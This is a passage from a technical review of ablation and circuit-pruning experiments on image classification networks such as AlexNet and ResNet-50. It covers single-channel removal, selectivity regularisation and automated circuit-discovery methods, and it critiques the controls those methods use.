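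The total size of a channel's weights (the sum of their absolute values) correlated with both kinds of damage. Engineers who shrink networks have long used this measure to decide which channels to discard. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) also examines the link between weight size and damage, by removing each neuron in turn and counting how many of the most damaging removals involve neurons with large weights. It ranks neurons by how much removing them lowers the network's overall accuracy, so a neuron like the bed channel would rank low.

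Selectivity can also help predict which class removing a channel will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They fitted a simple classifier to make this prediction from a channel's selectivity for each class, using the conv5 channels of three copies. The classifier was right for 38% of the channels in the other two copies, and a version that used the channel's match with named concepts was right for 39%. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right about 0.3% of the time. What a channel responds to is therefore strong evidence about what its removal will damage, although most predictions of the worst-hit class were wrong.

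All of this assumes that channels are a natural unit to remove. Zhou and colleagues checked this with the random rotation described earlier, in conv5 of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet-18. If **u**₁ to **u**_n are the new axes after the rotation, then at any position in the image

Σ_i (**u**_i · **a**)² = Σ_k a_k²

so, averaged over a full set of axes, removing a random direction takes away as much squared activation as removing a channel. The two differ in how they distribute it. Suppose that only one of 256 channels is active at some position, with a value of 16. Removing that channel takes away all 16, and removing any other channel takes away nothing. A random direction takes away a piece of length about 1 whichever direction it is, because 16²/256 = 1. Removing a channel therefore disturbs some photographs a lot and others not at all, while removing a random direction disturbs nearly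 all of them slightly. This fits the larger class drops that Zhou and colleagues found for channels. For overall accuracy, the gap between channels and random directions was tiny.

Training partly determines how much a class depends on one channel. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of the scene network with batch normalisation in every convolutional layer. It was about as accurate as the original, but removing single channels did less harm to particular classes. Dropout, which switches off random channels during training, had a stronger effect. With half of conv5 switched off at every step, the network couldn't depend on one bed channel to recognise bedrooms, and the maximum class drops in conv5 shrank greatly. Fewer conv5 channels matched a nameable concept, and overall accuracy was 2% lower. In conv4, one layer earlier, the maximum class drops grew.

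A small drop in accuracy after removing one channel means less if the network was trained with dropout. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that such a network can copy information into several units, with only enough copies to withstand the dropout rate. Their dropout networks, trained on either true or shuffled labels, lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units exceeded the rate used in training. Beyond that rate, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. Removing one channel out of 256 takes away far less than dropout at a rate of one half does during training.

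### Which channels matter for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues extended the class-by-class approach two years later, using the VGG-16 scene network from the earlier ski-resort example. They ranked the channels on training images and tested the removals on held-out images, which avoids the bias in the greedy experiment.

Accuracy at telling ski resorts from everything else fell from 81.4% to 64.0% without the top four channels and to 53.5% without the top twenty. These figures understate the loss because they average the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of other scenes that it correctly rejects. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, it recognised about 63% of the ski resorts when intact, 28% without the four channels and 7% without the twenty.

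Removing the twenty channels lowered accuracy over all 365 classes by only 0.7 points. Multiplied by the number of classes, that is a total loss of about 256 points, of which ski resorts would account for roughly a fifth. The rest averages about half a point for each of the other classes.

Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every class and found the same pattern as for ski resorts. Removing a class's top twenty channels lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. Keeping only those twenty and removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points on average, similar to the drop for ski resorts.

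The sets of 20 most important channels for each of the 365 scene classes overlap. Together they have 7,300 places, but there are only 512 channels, so each channel is in the top 20 for about 14 classes on average. The channels that best matched named concepts were also the ones that mattered to many classes, while channels that mattered to only one class, or to none, were harder to name. A channel for snow, for example, helps the network recognize other scenes besides ski resorts. The results therefore support the view that the network builds its scene classes from shared parts more than the view that it has a separate channel for a class such as ski resorts.

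### Training without selective channels

Leavitt and Morcos were not persuaded that class-by-class losses settled the matter. They argued that removing one unit can mislead because of redundancy, and that it can't answer the question they cared about, whether networks need to learn selective units in the first place. So they changed the training. To the usual loss they added a term for the selectivity index averaged over the channels of each layer and then over the layers:

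loss = classification loss − α · average SI

Training minimizes the loss. A negative α makes selectivity raise the loss, so training suppresses selectivity, while a positive α makes training encourage it. The table shows how suppressing selectivity affected test accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Network and images | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
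| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 times lower | no detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2% |
| VGG-16 type, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | fell by about 1% |

Encouraging selectivity did harm from the smallest dose they tried. At the strongest setting, the accuracy of ResNet-18 fell to about 25%.

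A network could get around the penalty by mixing its channels, so that no single channel is selective but some weighted sum of them is. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, which suggests that training had really suppressed selectivity. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they could recover stayed about the same. These layers are closest to those where Zhou and Bau found their strongest effects.

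Ablation tests whether a trained network uses a channel, while changing the training tests whether another network could do without channels of that kind. Meta AI (2020), which employed both authors, concluded that if networks without cat neurons recognise cats just as well, researchers should stop trying to understand networks through cat neurons. But a network that has cat neurons may still depend on them, because all its later weights developed with them in place. Conversely, the 23 points lost on youth hostels show that one AlexNet depended on its bed channel, but not that every good scene network needs one.

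Experiments by Ranadive and colleagues help explain why networks learn selective channels they don't need. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training images, then fell back in the early and middle blocks. Suppressing it in those blocks from the start of training lowered the network's final accuracy, but suppressing it from the second pass onwards made almost no difference. They conclude that many selective channels in the earlier parts of a finished network are left over from the beginning of training. They left the last block out of this experiment because they already considered selectivity there important. There is therefore more reason to doubt that a network needs a selective channel in its middle blocks than one near the output, but in both cases the experimenter has to remove the channel to find out.

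### Checking a channel's label

More recent work uses single-channel ablation more narrowly, to check whether computer-generated descriptions of channels are right. Programs can now write a short description of every channel in a network, usually from the images that activate it most.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, do most of their checking with pictures. They first discard channels that lack a clear preference, which they identify by strongest responses not much higher than the median. For each remaining channel, they take the 20 images that activate it most, crop them to the active region, sort the crops into groups, and use a model that matches images with text to propose concepts for each group. An image generator then makes new pictures of each concept. The label passes if enough of these pictures push the channel above a threshold that only 1% of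 ordinary images exceed. For ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the generated pictures passed the threshold, compared with 58% for labels from an older method. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which discards labels with below-average scores before computing the final average. Without that verification step, the new method scored 73%.

Generated pictures test what a channel responds to but not whether the network uses it, so Ji and colleagues turned to ablation. Channel 39 in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to the eyes of cats, and when they removed the channel, accuracy fell mainly on feline classes. They report a similar pattern in a vision transformer.

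If removing a channel labelled as detecting cats' eyes lowers accuracy on cat classes, that is good evidence that the channel contributes to recognising cats, but weaker evidence that it detects eyes. Removing a channel for whiskers or cat faces would also lower accuracy on those classes. A stricter test would compare photographs of cats with their eyes visible and hidden. If the channel detects eyes, removing it should lower accuracy only when the eyes are visible.

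There is a further limit if the channel is in the penultimate layer, where Ji and colleagues do most of their work. There, as in the last convolutional layer of InceptionV1, the experimenter can calculate the effect on every logit. If ā_k(x) is channel *k*'s average on photograph *x* and w_ck is its weight for class *c*, removing the channel changes the lead of the true class *y* over a rival *c* by

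−(w_yk − w_ck) · ā_k(x)

Removing a channel doesn't change the network's output for photographs in which that channel is inactive. If the channel has equal weight for "tabby" and "Egyptian cat", removing it won't make the network confuse the two more often, though the network may well mistake a tabby for something that isn't a cat. Ablation in this layer therefore mostly adds a count of how many answers change, and it is more informative in earlier layers.

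Inferring a channel's concept from the classes its removal harms is also risky. If removing a channel harms two classes, it might have taken away one feature they share or two different features, and the accuracy figures look the same in both cases. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) examines channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 that are relevant to two unrelated classes, and tries to distinguish them from channels that respond to something the classes share, such as features common to two breeds of dog. Zhou and colleagues could make sense of the losses on ambulances and pop bottles only after looking at the channel's images.

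Researchers can also test a channel's label by removing the labelled object from the image instead of removing the channel from the network. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to erase the object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene, then measures how far the channel's activation falls. If it barely falls, the label may be wrong, although the generator sometimes fails to erase the object or leaves artefacts. Even if erasing a bed lowers a channel's activation, removing that channel may not affect the network's ability to recognise bedrooms. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes a similar result in a network that reconstructs images, where some neurons reliably tracked speckle, a grainy kind of noise, but restoring them did not improve the reconstruction.

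## Experiments that remove a whole circuit

Removing one channel seldom stops a network from recognising a class. Zhou and colleagues removed channels in groups of ten, but these all came from a single layer. The parts of a network that compute a concept are often spread across several layers, and an experimenter has to find them all before removing them. Three methods published in 2025 and 2026 find circuits automatically and then test them by ablation.

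Granular Concept Circuits starts with one photograph and traces strong connections forward through the network. CODEC uses 50,000 photographs to find channels that tend to raise the winning logit together. NeurFlow starts with the logit of one class and works backwards. In all three, removing the chosen channels did much more damage than removing the comparison channels. However, the methods use different measures of damage, and some of the comparisons are more demanding than others.

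### Tracing connections forward from one photograph

Kwon and colleagues start with a photograph, which they call the query. A channel becomes a root if the query is in the top 1% of images in the dataset for how strongly it activates that channel. For example, a channel that responds to clocks will be a root when the query shows an unusually prominent clock. They then build a separate circuit from each root.

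To extend a circuit, they switch the root off and look for changes in the next layer. Let a_i be the activation of channel *i* in that layer, and a_i(−c) its activation when the root, channel *c*, is set to zero. The Neuron Sensitivity Score is

S_NS(c, i) = max(0, a_i − a_i(−c)) / Σ_j max(0, a_j − a_j(−c))

Suppose zeroing a wheel channel lowers a car channel by 3, a lorry channel by 2 and a spiral channel by 1, and raises a dog channel by 1. The scores are then 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. The dog channel scores zero because the formula ignores increases, so the circuits contain only excitatory connections. If the wheel channel also helps to identify cars by suppressing dogs, the search will not detect this. Peak over threshold, a statistical method for finding unusually large values, sets the cutoff score.

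The second score compares what the two channels respond to. If T_c is the set of photographs that activate channel *c* most, and T_i the same for channel *i*, the Semantic Flow Score is

S_SF(c, i) = |T_c ∩ T_i| / |T_c|

A score of 0.4 means that 40% of the root's top photographs are also top photographs for the other channel. Channel *i* joins the circuit if its sensitivity score passes the cutoff and its flow score is above the average for its layer. The search then repeats from channel *i* until no further channel passes. The search found 17 circuits in ResNet-50 for a photograph of a scoreboard, including one each for sky, flags and clocks.

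The flow score excludes channels that depend on the root but respond to something unrelated. It also favours circuits in which much the same concept recurs from layer to layer. From a photograph of a peacock, for example, Kwon and colleagues traced a circuit that runs from broad blue tones through blue scales to blue patterns on decorative objects. The car detector in InceptionV1 instead combines windows, wheels and car bodies. The photographs that most strongly activate a window channel may well show houses, and this search would then miss the window channel's connection to the car channel.

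Kwon and colleagues ran the removal test described earlier on four convolutional networks, with these average logits:

| Network | Intact | Without the circuits | Without random channels | Without channels outside the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

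The most favourable result came from ResNet-50, where removing the circuits lowered the logit by 10.8 and removing random channels lowered it by 1.5, a ratio of about seven. In MobileNetV3, a compact network designed for phones, the drops were 4.4 and 2.3, a ratio of about 1.9.

These figures are logits on the query itself, not accuracy, so they don't show how the removal affects other photographs or classes. The sky circuit from the scoreboard photograph presumably helps the network recognise airliners too, but testing this would require photographs of airliners. Kwon and colleagues also write of "ablating all neurons within each identified circuit", which could mean removing a photograph's circuits one by one or all together. If they removed all 17 scoreboard circuits together, the drop would not show that any one of them, such as the clock circuit, mattered on its own.

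The design also makes a large drop likely, because the test zeroes the channels on the same query used to select them. The roots are channels that are exceptionally active on the query, and the other channels are added because zeroing an earlier channel changed their activity on it. A search that ignored the flow score, and therefore concepts, might well beat random removal too. A more informative test would find a clock circuit using one photograph, remove it while the network processes a photograph of a different clock, and compare the result with removing equally active channels.

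Kwon and colleagues checked whether the result depends on the cutoff for the sensitivity score. In ResNet-50, they loosened it from the 95th percentile to the 60th, which admits more channels. The average logit dropped by 10.8 at the 95th percentile, 10.2 at the 90th, 6.9 at the 80th and 9.8 at the 70th, so including more channels did not increase the drop. They suggest that only a small part of the network is active for any one query. The intact network's average logit varied from 16.5 to 17.3 between runs, which suggests that each run used different photographs. This may explain some of the unevenness in the drops.

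For three vision transformers they reported accuracy, because the normalisation layers in those networks can mask changes in logits. Removing the circuits lowered average accuracy from 73.6% to 39.7%, while removing random units lowered it only to 72.8%. Removing the circuits therefore changes many answers, at least in transformers, but we can't tell from the average which classes lost accuracy.

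Their university, KAIST, described the result much more strongly in its November 2025 press release *How Does AI Think?*, which said that the ablations had "directly demonstrated" that a circuit recognises its concept. But the drop shows only that the network's output depended on those channels. The same drop would occur if the "clock" circuit responded to any pale disc.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that gives more direct evidence of what a circuit represents. ResNet-50 had mistaken a schipperke, a small black dog, for a soccer ball. They took the circuits for this photograph from the network's last block and either zeroed or doubled each one. Zeroing a circuit that responded to soccer balls greatly increased the schipperke logit. Of the circuits they doubled, one for black objects increased it most. General damage to the network would be unlikely to produce changes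 in the directions expected from the circuits' labels.

As in InceptionV1, an experimenter can use the weights of ResNet-50's final channels to calculate the effect of removing them. If a circuit consists of such channels, with average activations ā_k over the image and weights w_k for "schipperke", zeroing it subtracts Σ_k w_k ā_k from the schipperke logit. Doubling its activations adds the same amount, so the two tests give the same information.

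Kwon and colleagues also found a wheel circuit shared by photographs of tanks, minibuses and moving vans. It is well suited to a class-by-class test, because removing it should lower accuracy on wheeled vehicles and little else. Their evidence for the circuit consists of pictures of what its channels respond to. They acknowledge that one concept may be spread over several pathways, especially with strict cutoffs, so the network might still detect wheels without this circuit.

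### Channels that contribute to the same answer

The "black widow" experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, in which Joshua Melander, Zaki Alaoui and colleagues introduce CODEC. The experiment measures damage separately for each class, as a test of the wheel circuit would need to. It also selects channels by how much they contribute to the network's answer, since a channel can be very active without affecting the answer.

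To measure contributions, Melander and colleagues use Integrated Gradients. This technique starts from a baseline image, such as a blank one, and fades in the photograph as a number α goes from 0 to 1. If *y* is the highest logit and h_j is the activation of unit *j* (one position in one channel), the unit's contribution is

C_j = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα) dα

At each small step, the formula multiplies the change in the unit's activation by the logit's sensitivity to that unit, then adds up the products. Melander and colleagues use ten steps. The contributions of all the units in a layer add up to the change in the logit between the baseline and the photograph.

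A simpler score, activation multiplied by gradient, uses only the finished photograph and can miss channels that matter. Suppose *y* = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) and both activations rise steadily from 0 to 1. At the end, a small change in either one has no effect on *y*, so the simpler score is zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives each a score of 0.5, because both contribute until their sum reaches 1 halfway through. Yet removing either channel alone leaves *y* at 1, because the other is enough. The ablations are therefore a real test of the method, since a contribution does not predict what removing a channel will do, even though Melander and colleagues describe contributions as a direct causal measure.

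They add up each channel's contributions over all positions, keep the positive ones, and repeat this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Then they look for groups of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct each photograph's list of contributions **c** as

**c** ≈ D**z**

where each column of the matrix D is a mode, meaning a set of non-negative weights on the channels, and **z** states how strongly each mode is present. Training minimises the squared error, while a threshold sets small entries of **z** to zero. For a layer with 1,024 channels they allow 3,072 modes. The reconstructions account for about 85% of the variance on average.

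The autoencoder never receives the class labels. Melander and colleagues use them afterwards to find the modes whose strength correlates best with a class. For "black widow", they took the two best modes and removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights, which selectively harmed that class. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks of three convolutional layers each, and 2% is about 20 channels in a block with 1,024 outputs or 41 in a block with 2,048. Because these channels all belong to one block, the experiment removes only part of a circuit and leaves the earlier stages in place.

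They applied the procedure to all 1,000 classes and compared the target and off-target curves described earlier, using a randomly chosen class as the off-target one. They also ran the same analysis on activations instead of contributions. Ablating a target class completely took fewer channels when they chose them by contribution than by activation. This is a harder comparison than random removal, because the modes found from activations also consist of channels that are active together and correlate with the class.

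The difference may arise partly because some channels are very active on a class but lower its score. Melander and colleagues saw signs of this in a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the most prominent units of a class's activation modes harmed recognition of other classes more than recognition of the class itself. Overall, ablation worked less well in the transformer than in ResNet-50, even with units chosen by contribution.

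In ResNet-50, removing a class's channels is not very selective in the early blocks, but selectivity rises sharply between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may begin to represent meaning differently at this depth. But the architecture also changes there. Counting from 0, as they do, block 6 is the last with 512 output channels, while block 7 has 1,024 and works on an image of half the width and height. Removing 2% therefore means removing about 10 channels in block 6 and 20 in block 7, and with twice as many channels the network has more room for specialised ones. The number of modes also doubles, but this probably isn't the cause, because varying it from one to five times the number of channels made little difference to selectivity. The same change in architecture comes four blocks later in ResNet-152, so repeating the experiment there would help decide between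 the explanations.

CODEC can also find channels for a category that isn't one of the network's classes. Melander and colleagues labelled every photograph as dog or not dog, added together all the modes that correlated with "dog" at more than 0.2, and removed the channels with the largest weights from blocks 12 to 15. The network could no longer classify dogs, but its accuracy on other classes was largely unaffected.

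This result could mean that the network has shared dog channels, or merely that the procedure had collected a separate set for each breed. The cutoff of 0.2 makes the second explanation unlikely. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, so 11.8% of the photographs show dogs and 0.1% show any one breed. If a mode is active only for one breed, its correlation with "dog" can be at most

√[(0.001 × 0.882) / (0.118 × 0.999)] ≈ 0.09

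A mode can reach 0.2 only if it is active for at least six breeds. The removal therefore targeted features that several breeds share, making it one of the better examples of ablating a concept broader than a single class.

Keeping only the selected channels in a block left a network that could classify only the target class, for dogs as well as black widows. Accuracy on the target class is weak evidence that the retained channels detect it, because they might simply push every answer towards that class. A network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would also score 100% on black widows and zero on the other 999 classes. The ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by also counting how often the network misclassified other scenes as ski resorts.

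### Working backwards from a class

Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurFlow*, build a circuit from the output down. They take the photographs that the network assigns to a class and cut them into about 2,500 patches of three sizes. A channel's concept, in their definition, is the set of 50 patches that activate it most. They then look in the layer below for the channel's "core concept neurons", the small group whose removal changes this set most. If V_a is the set of top patches for channel *a*, and V_a(−S) is its set after removing the group *S*, they want the group that minimises

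|V_a ∩ V_a(−S)|, with at most τ channels in *S*

They usually set τ to 16. This definition covers what a channel responds to but not how strongly. If removing a group halved the channel's response to every patch, the top 50 would stay the same and the group would seem unimportant, even though the layers above would receive a much weaker signal.

There are more than 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 channels from a layer of 2,048, so trying them all is impossible. Cao and colleagues use Integrated Gradients to score each channel's effect on the channel above, and take the 16 with the largest absolute scores. Unlike Granular Concept Circuits, NeurFlow can therefore include channels that suppress the one above. To check this selection method, they compared each chosen group with 100 random groups of the same size. The random groups rarely changed the top patches more than the chosen group did, and when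 they did, the margin was negligible. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that their groups are close to the best possible. The comparison shows that the groups are far better than chance, but it can't show that they are close to the best, because 100 random draws are very unlikely to include one of the best groups.

A more informative comparison is with ranking channels by the size of their weights, the method used for the car circuit in InceptionV1. In ResNet-50, Cao and colleagues found that removing the 16 channels their method chose left 8.2 percentage points fewer of the original top patches in place than removing 16 chosen by weight, a difference of about four patches out of 50. In GoogLeNet, which is the same network as InceptionV1, the difference was only 1.3 points, or less than one patch. In that network, at least, the weights between neighbouring layers identify the influential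 channels almost as well as their method does.

The full circuit starts with the class logit and its 16 core channels in the layer below. Each of those channels has 16 core channels of its own in the next layer down, and so on. These groups overlap, so the second set has fewer than 256 channels. Cao and colleagues built circuits for 50 randomly chosen classes in ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. They masked the circuits' channels either in a single layer or in every layer from the output down to a chosen depth. For comparison, they masked the same number of randomly chosen channels.

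Masking the core channels always lowered accuracy more than masking random ones, and the gap grew in layers further below the logits. It was widest at layer 5a of GoogLeNet, the second layer below the logits in the circuit, where masking the core channels cut accuracy to nearly zero and random masking had a minimal effect. The circuit could include up to 256 of that layer's 832 channels, almost a third, so it may not be small there. But the random masking result shows that the number of channels alone does not explain the loss.

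The reverse test kept the core channels and masked the rest. Accuracy held up much better than when random channels were kept, but it was unstable when each group had only 4 or 8 members. With 20 or 24 members, tested on ten classes, the loss in accuracy was negligible. Enlarging the groups by half, using channels that another method ranked as important, made almost no difference in ResNet-50, but in GoogLeNet it improved performance by 25% at layer 5b, just below the logits.

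Cao and colleagues conclude that a large enough circuit is complete. The ResNet-50 result shows that the circuit is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out duplicates elsewhere in the network. If two groups of channels can both detect a shark's fin, adding the second to a circuit that already has the first will not raise accuracy, even though the network contains both.

Other methods choose partly different channels. With sets of equal size, NeurFlow shares 72% of its channels with NeuronMCT in ResNet-50 and 79% in GoogLeNet, but only about half with NeuCEPT. Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow and NeuCEPT by ablation on three classes. Masking NeuCEPT's groups did not change the network's confidence for "bald eagle" or "great white shark", while masking NeurFlow's changed it substantially. Masking either method's groups could change the prediction for "bee". NeurFlow's channels mattered more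 in these examples, but three classes are too few to show how often that holds.

Cao and colleagues also used "bee" to test concepts smaller than a class. Earlier work reported that photographs ResNet-50 labels as bees often contain flower petals, and concluded that the network relies on the petals. Cao and colleagues looked at photographs that the network wrongly labelled as bees. In the last block, they found groups of channels for pink petals and for green backgrounds, both active in most of these photographs. When they masked either group, the probabilities changed drastically and the network stopped labelling the photographs as bees. Masking random channels had a negligible effect.

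They also checked the labels by finding the images whose "bee" logit fell most when they masked each group. These images did contain petals or green backgrounds. This is better evidence about a concept than a drop in a class's accuracy, because the damage depends on what is in the picture. The evidence would be stronger with a measurement, such as the average fall in the logit for bees with and without flowers. Masking the petal group when the network classifies photographs of daisies would also help to establish whether the channels detect petals in general or only petals as a sign of bees.

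### Controls, classes and reused photographs

The three experiments are hard to rank, because each is strong where another is weak.

| | Granular Concept Circuits | CODEC | NeurFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts from | one photograph | contributions over 50,000 photographs | one class logit |
| Removes channels from | several layers | one block at a time | one layer or several |
| Compares with | random channels and channels outside the circuit | channels chosen by activation | random channels |
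| Measures | logits on 100 photographs | accuracy on target and off-target classes | accuracy, using circuits for 50 classes |

Random channels are a weak control, and this affects Granular Concept Circuits most because its roots are channels with unusually high activation. CODEC's comparison with activation modes comes closest to controlling for activity, but it does not match the two sets channel by channel.

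CODEC also provides the best evidence that a loss of accuracy is confined to the target class, but it compares the target with only a random other class. ImageNet has six classes of spider. If the target is "black widow", the chance that a random other class is also a spider is 5 in 999, so the comparison will nearly always be with something like a teapot or a lorry. Accuracy on teapots would stay high whether the removed channels detect black widows, all spiders or anything with eight legs. To tell these apart, the experimenter would have to report the drops in accuracy for tarantulas and garden spiders separately.

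NeurFlow's masking results give no separate curve for off-target classes. The random sets show that the network still works after losing that many channels, but they don't show that removing the core channels damages only the target class. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025), which examines networks that several parties train jointly, has the same gap. It finds a class's circuit by training an on-off gate for every channel, and defines necessity as the accuracy that remains on the target class after the circuit is removed. That measure does not distinguish damage to the class from damage to the whole network.

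The methods also differ in how closely the search for a circuit resembles the later test. The two are most alike in Granular Concept Circuits, which zeroes channels on the same photograph in both. NeurFlow, like CODEC, chooses channels with gradients, so its search never directly measures the damage reported in the test, but it also uses ImageNet's validation photographs for both steps. *Certified Circuits* (2026) evaluates its class circuits on other image collections, including corrupted photographs, but it keeps only the circuit instead of removing it. Removal experiments could use new photographs just as easily.

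## Experiments that keep only the circuit

Instead of removing a circuit, researchers can keep it and switch off everything else, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient. CODEC and NeurFlow use this test to supplement removal, while a group at Harvard and the developers of a method called Certified Circuits use it as their main evidence. They found that a small part of a network can recognise a class almost as well as the whole network, and sometimes much better. The better results are harder to interpret, because a network with most of its parts switched off may give the same answer to every photograph.

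### Reproducing a single channel

The Harvard work began with a modest aim. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for circuits that reproduce the activations of one channel, without asking what the channel is for. They removed connections between channels instead of whole channels. Let f(x) be the channel's response to photograph *x* in the intact network, and f_S(x) its response when only the connections in the set *S* remain. They wanted the set that minimises

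Σ_i |f(x_i) − f_S(x_i)|, with at most κ connections in *S*

The remaining connections keep their trained weights. If the experimenters retrained the circuit, it might learn a new way to do the job, and its success would not be evidence of how the original network does it.

There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so Hamblin and colleagues scored each connection separately and kept those with the highest scores. If a_j(p) is what connection *j* adds at position *p*, and *P* is the number of positions, their preferred score is

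(1/P) Σ_p |a_j(p) · ∂f/∂a_j(p)|

The score is the absolute value of activation multiplied by gradient, so a connection that strongly suppresses the channel scores as high as one that strongly excites it.

The researchers ran these experiments on AlexNet, VGG-11, Inception, ResNet-18 and a version of AlexNet trained to use fewer connections. For 60 channels in each network, they kept between 99% and 0.1% of the connections leading to the channel and compared its activations with the original ones on 2,000 photographs. Choosing connections by gradient-based scores preserved the activations better than choosing them by the size of their weights. In the specially trained AlexNet, all 896 channels of the last three convolutional layers still had a correlation above 0.99 with their original activations after half of the connections were removed. When a fifth or less remained, only some channels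 kept nearly the same activations.

Correlation is a lenient measure here, because a circuit that halved the channel's response to every photograph would still score a perfect 1. Hamblin and colleagues point out that the original activations are easy to recover from such a circuit. An experimenter can recover them by doubling the responses, but the next layer of the network would still receive half the signal.

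The smallest circuits are small enough to draw. One channel in AlexNet's third layer has 12,864 connections leading to it, and keeping only 13 of them produces activations that correlate highly with the original. Hamblin and colleagues followed the strongest of these and concluded that the channel responds mostly to a magenta dot to the right of centre, although its visualisation suggests something far more complicated. Few channels can be cut down this far. Keeping 0.1% of the connections in the specially trained AlexNet left 81% of the circuits with no unbroken path from the image to the channel.

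Hamblin and colleagues' best evidence about what a circuit represents comes from a channel in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that responds both to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The two kinds of picture might share a feature that people overlook, or the network might compute two separate things and add them together in one channel. To find out, they built one circuit from the terrier pictures and another from the metal pictures, then tested each on both. As they removed more connections, each circuit lost its response to the other kind of picture well before it lost its response to its own. If the channel detected a single shared feature, the two responses should have faded together.

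The control experiment divided the pictures at random, so that each half contained both terriers and metal. Circuits built from these halves were nearly identical and worked equally well on either half. The terrier and metal circuits therefore differed because of what the pictures showed, not merely because they were built from different pictures. They shared most of their connections in the first layer, where channels respond to edges and spots, but differed in later layers.

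A channel with only one apparent meaning can also divide in this way. Another AlexNet channel responds to concentric circles. A circuit built from its response to a single arc kept responding to arcs of other sizes but stopped responding to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, built from an arc at a different angle, shared less than a tenth of its connections with the first. The apparent circle detector is thus partly a collection of arc detectors, and a circuit built from too narrow a set of pictures would include only some of them.

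### A circuit for every class in AlexNet

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) applied the method to AlexNet's 1,000 class logits. For each class, they scored all the weights by activation multiplied by gradient, averaged over a few training photographs (four were enough for a stable ranking). They then set weights to zero, starting with the lowest scores. They pruned the three fully connected layers first, then the five convolutional layers, and stopped when performance fell below a threshold.

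Measuring that performance takes some care, because a circuit for minivans produces only one meaningful logit. Andrade and Konkle substitute this logit for the intact network's own "minivan" logit, leave the other 999 as they were, and check which is highest. The circuit therefore has to compete with rivals at full strength. Let H_c be the share of photographs of class *c* that receive the answer *c*, and F_c the share of all other photographs that receive it. The circuit substitution accuracy is

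CSA_c = H_c − F_c

H_c is the hit rate and F_c is the false-alarm rate. A circuit that made the network label every image "minivan" would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, and would score zero.

Pruning can also shift a logit up or down by about the same amount on every photograph, which would make the circuit win or lose too often. To correct for this, Andrade and Konkle added a constant to the circuit's logit and chose the value that gave the highest CSA. They chose the constant and the stopping point on 20 validation photographs per class and tested the finished circuits on the other 30, which separates selection from testing more cleanly than most of the removal experiments do.

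On the new photographs the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network, or 90.9% of its performance. The AlexNet circuits kept about half of the weights, but the exact share is uncertain because Andrade and Konkle give the average sparsity as 45.3% without defining the term. They probably mean the share removed, which would leave 54.7%, since they write of "increasing circuit sparsities" as they prune further. In the 2022 paper by Hamblin and colleagues, however, a circuit with a sparsity of 0.1 keeps 10% of its connections, and by that definition the AlexNet circuits would keep 45.3%.

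In a related study, *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) found much smaller circuits. Their AlexNet circuits needed a median of only 5.0% of connections to reach 85% of the full network's CSA. The slightly lower target can hardly explain a tenfold difference in size. The stopping rule might explain more of it, since performance in this study rose before it fell as connections were removed. The circuits reached 188% of the full network's score with a median of 13.3% of connections left.

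The group has since changed its pruning method. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) prune positive and negative connections separately, so that a circuit keeps a balance of excitation and inhibition. They also decide how much to cut from each layer by measuring how much further cuts there would reduce performance. The resulting 1,000 circuits, one per class, use 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the full network.

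Such results show that about a twentieth of AlexNet's weights can recognise a class, but not that the full network recognises it in the same way. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raises this concern about the language-model circuits of Gao and colleagues, whose main results its author replicated. The risk of finding a different mechanism is greatest when a program searches many candidate circuits for one that performs well, because the search can build a solution from parts the full network doesn't use for the task. The Harvard method carries less of this risk because it uses gradients taken in the intact network to decide the order in which to remove weights. It uses performance only to decide where to stop, how to divide the cuts between layers and what constant to add.

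### How much the circuits share

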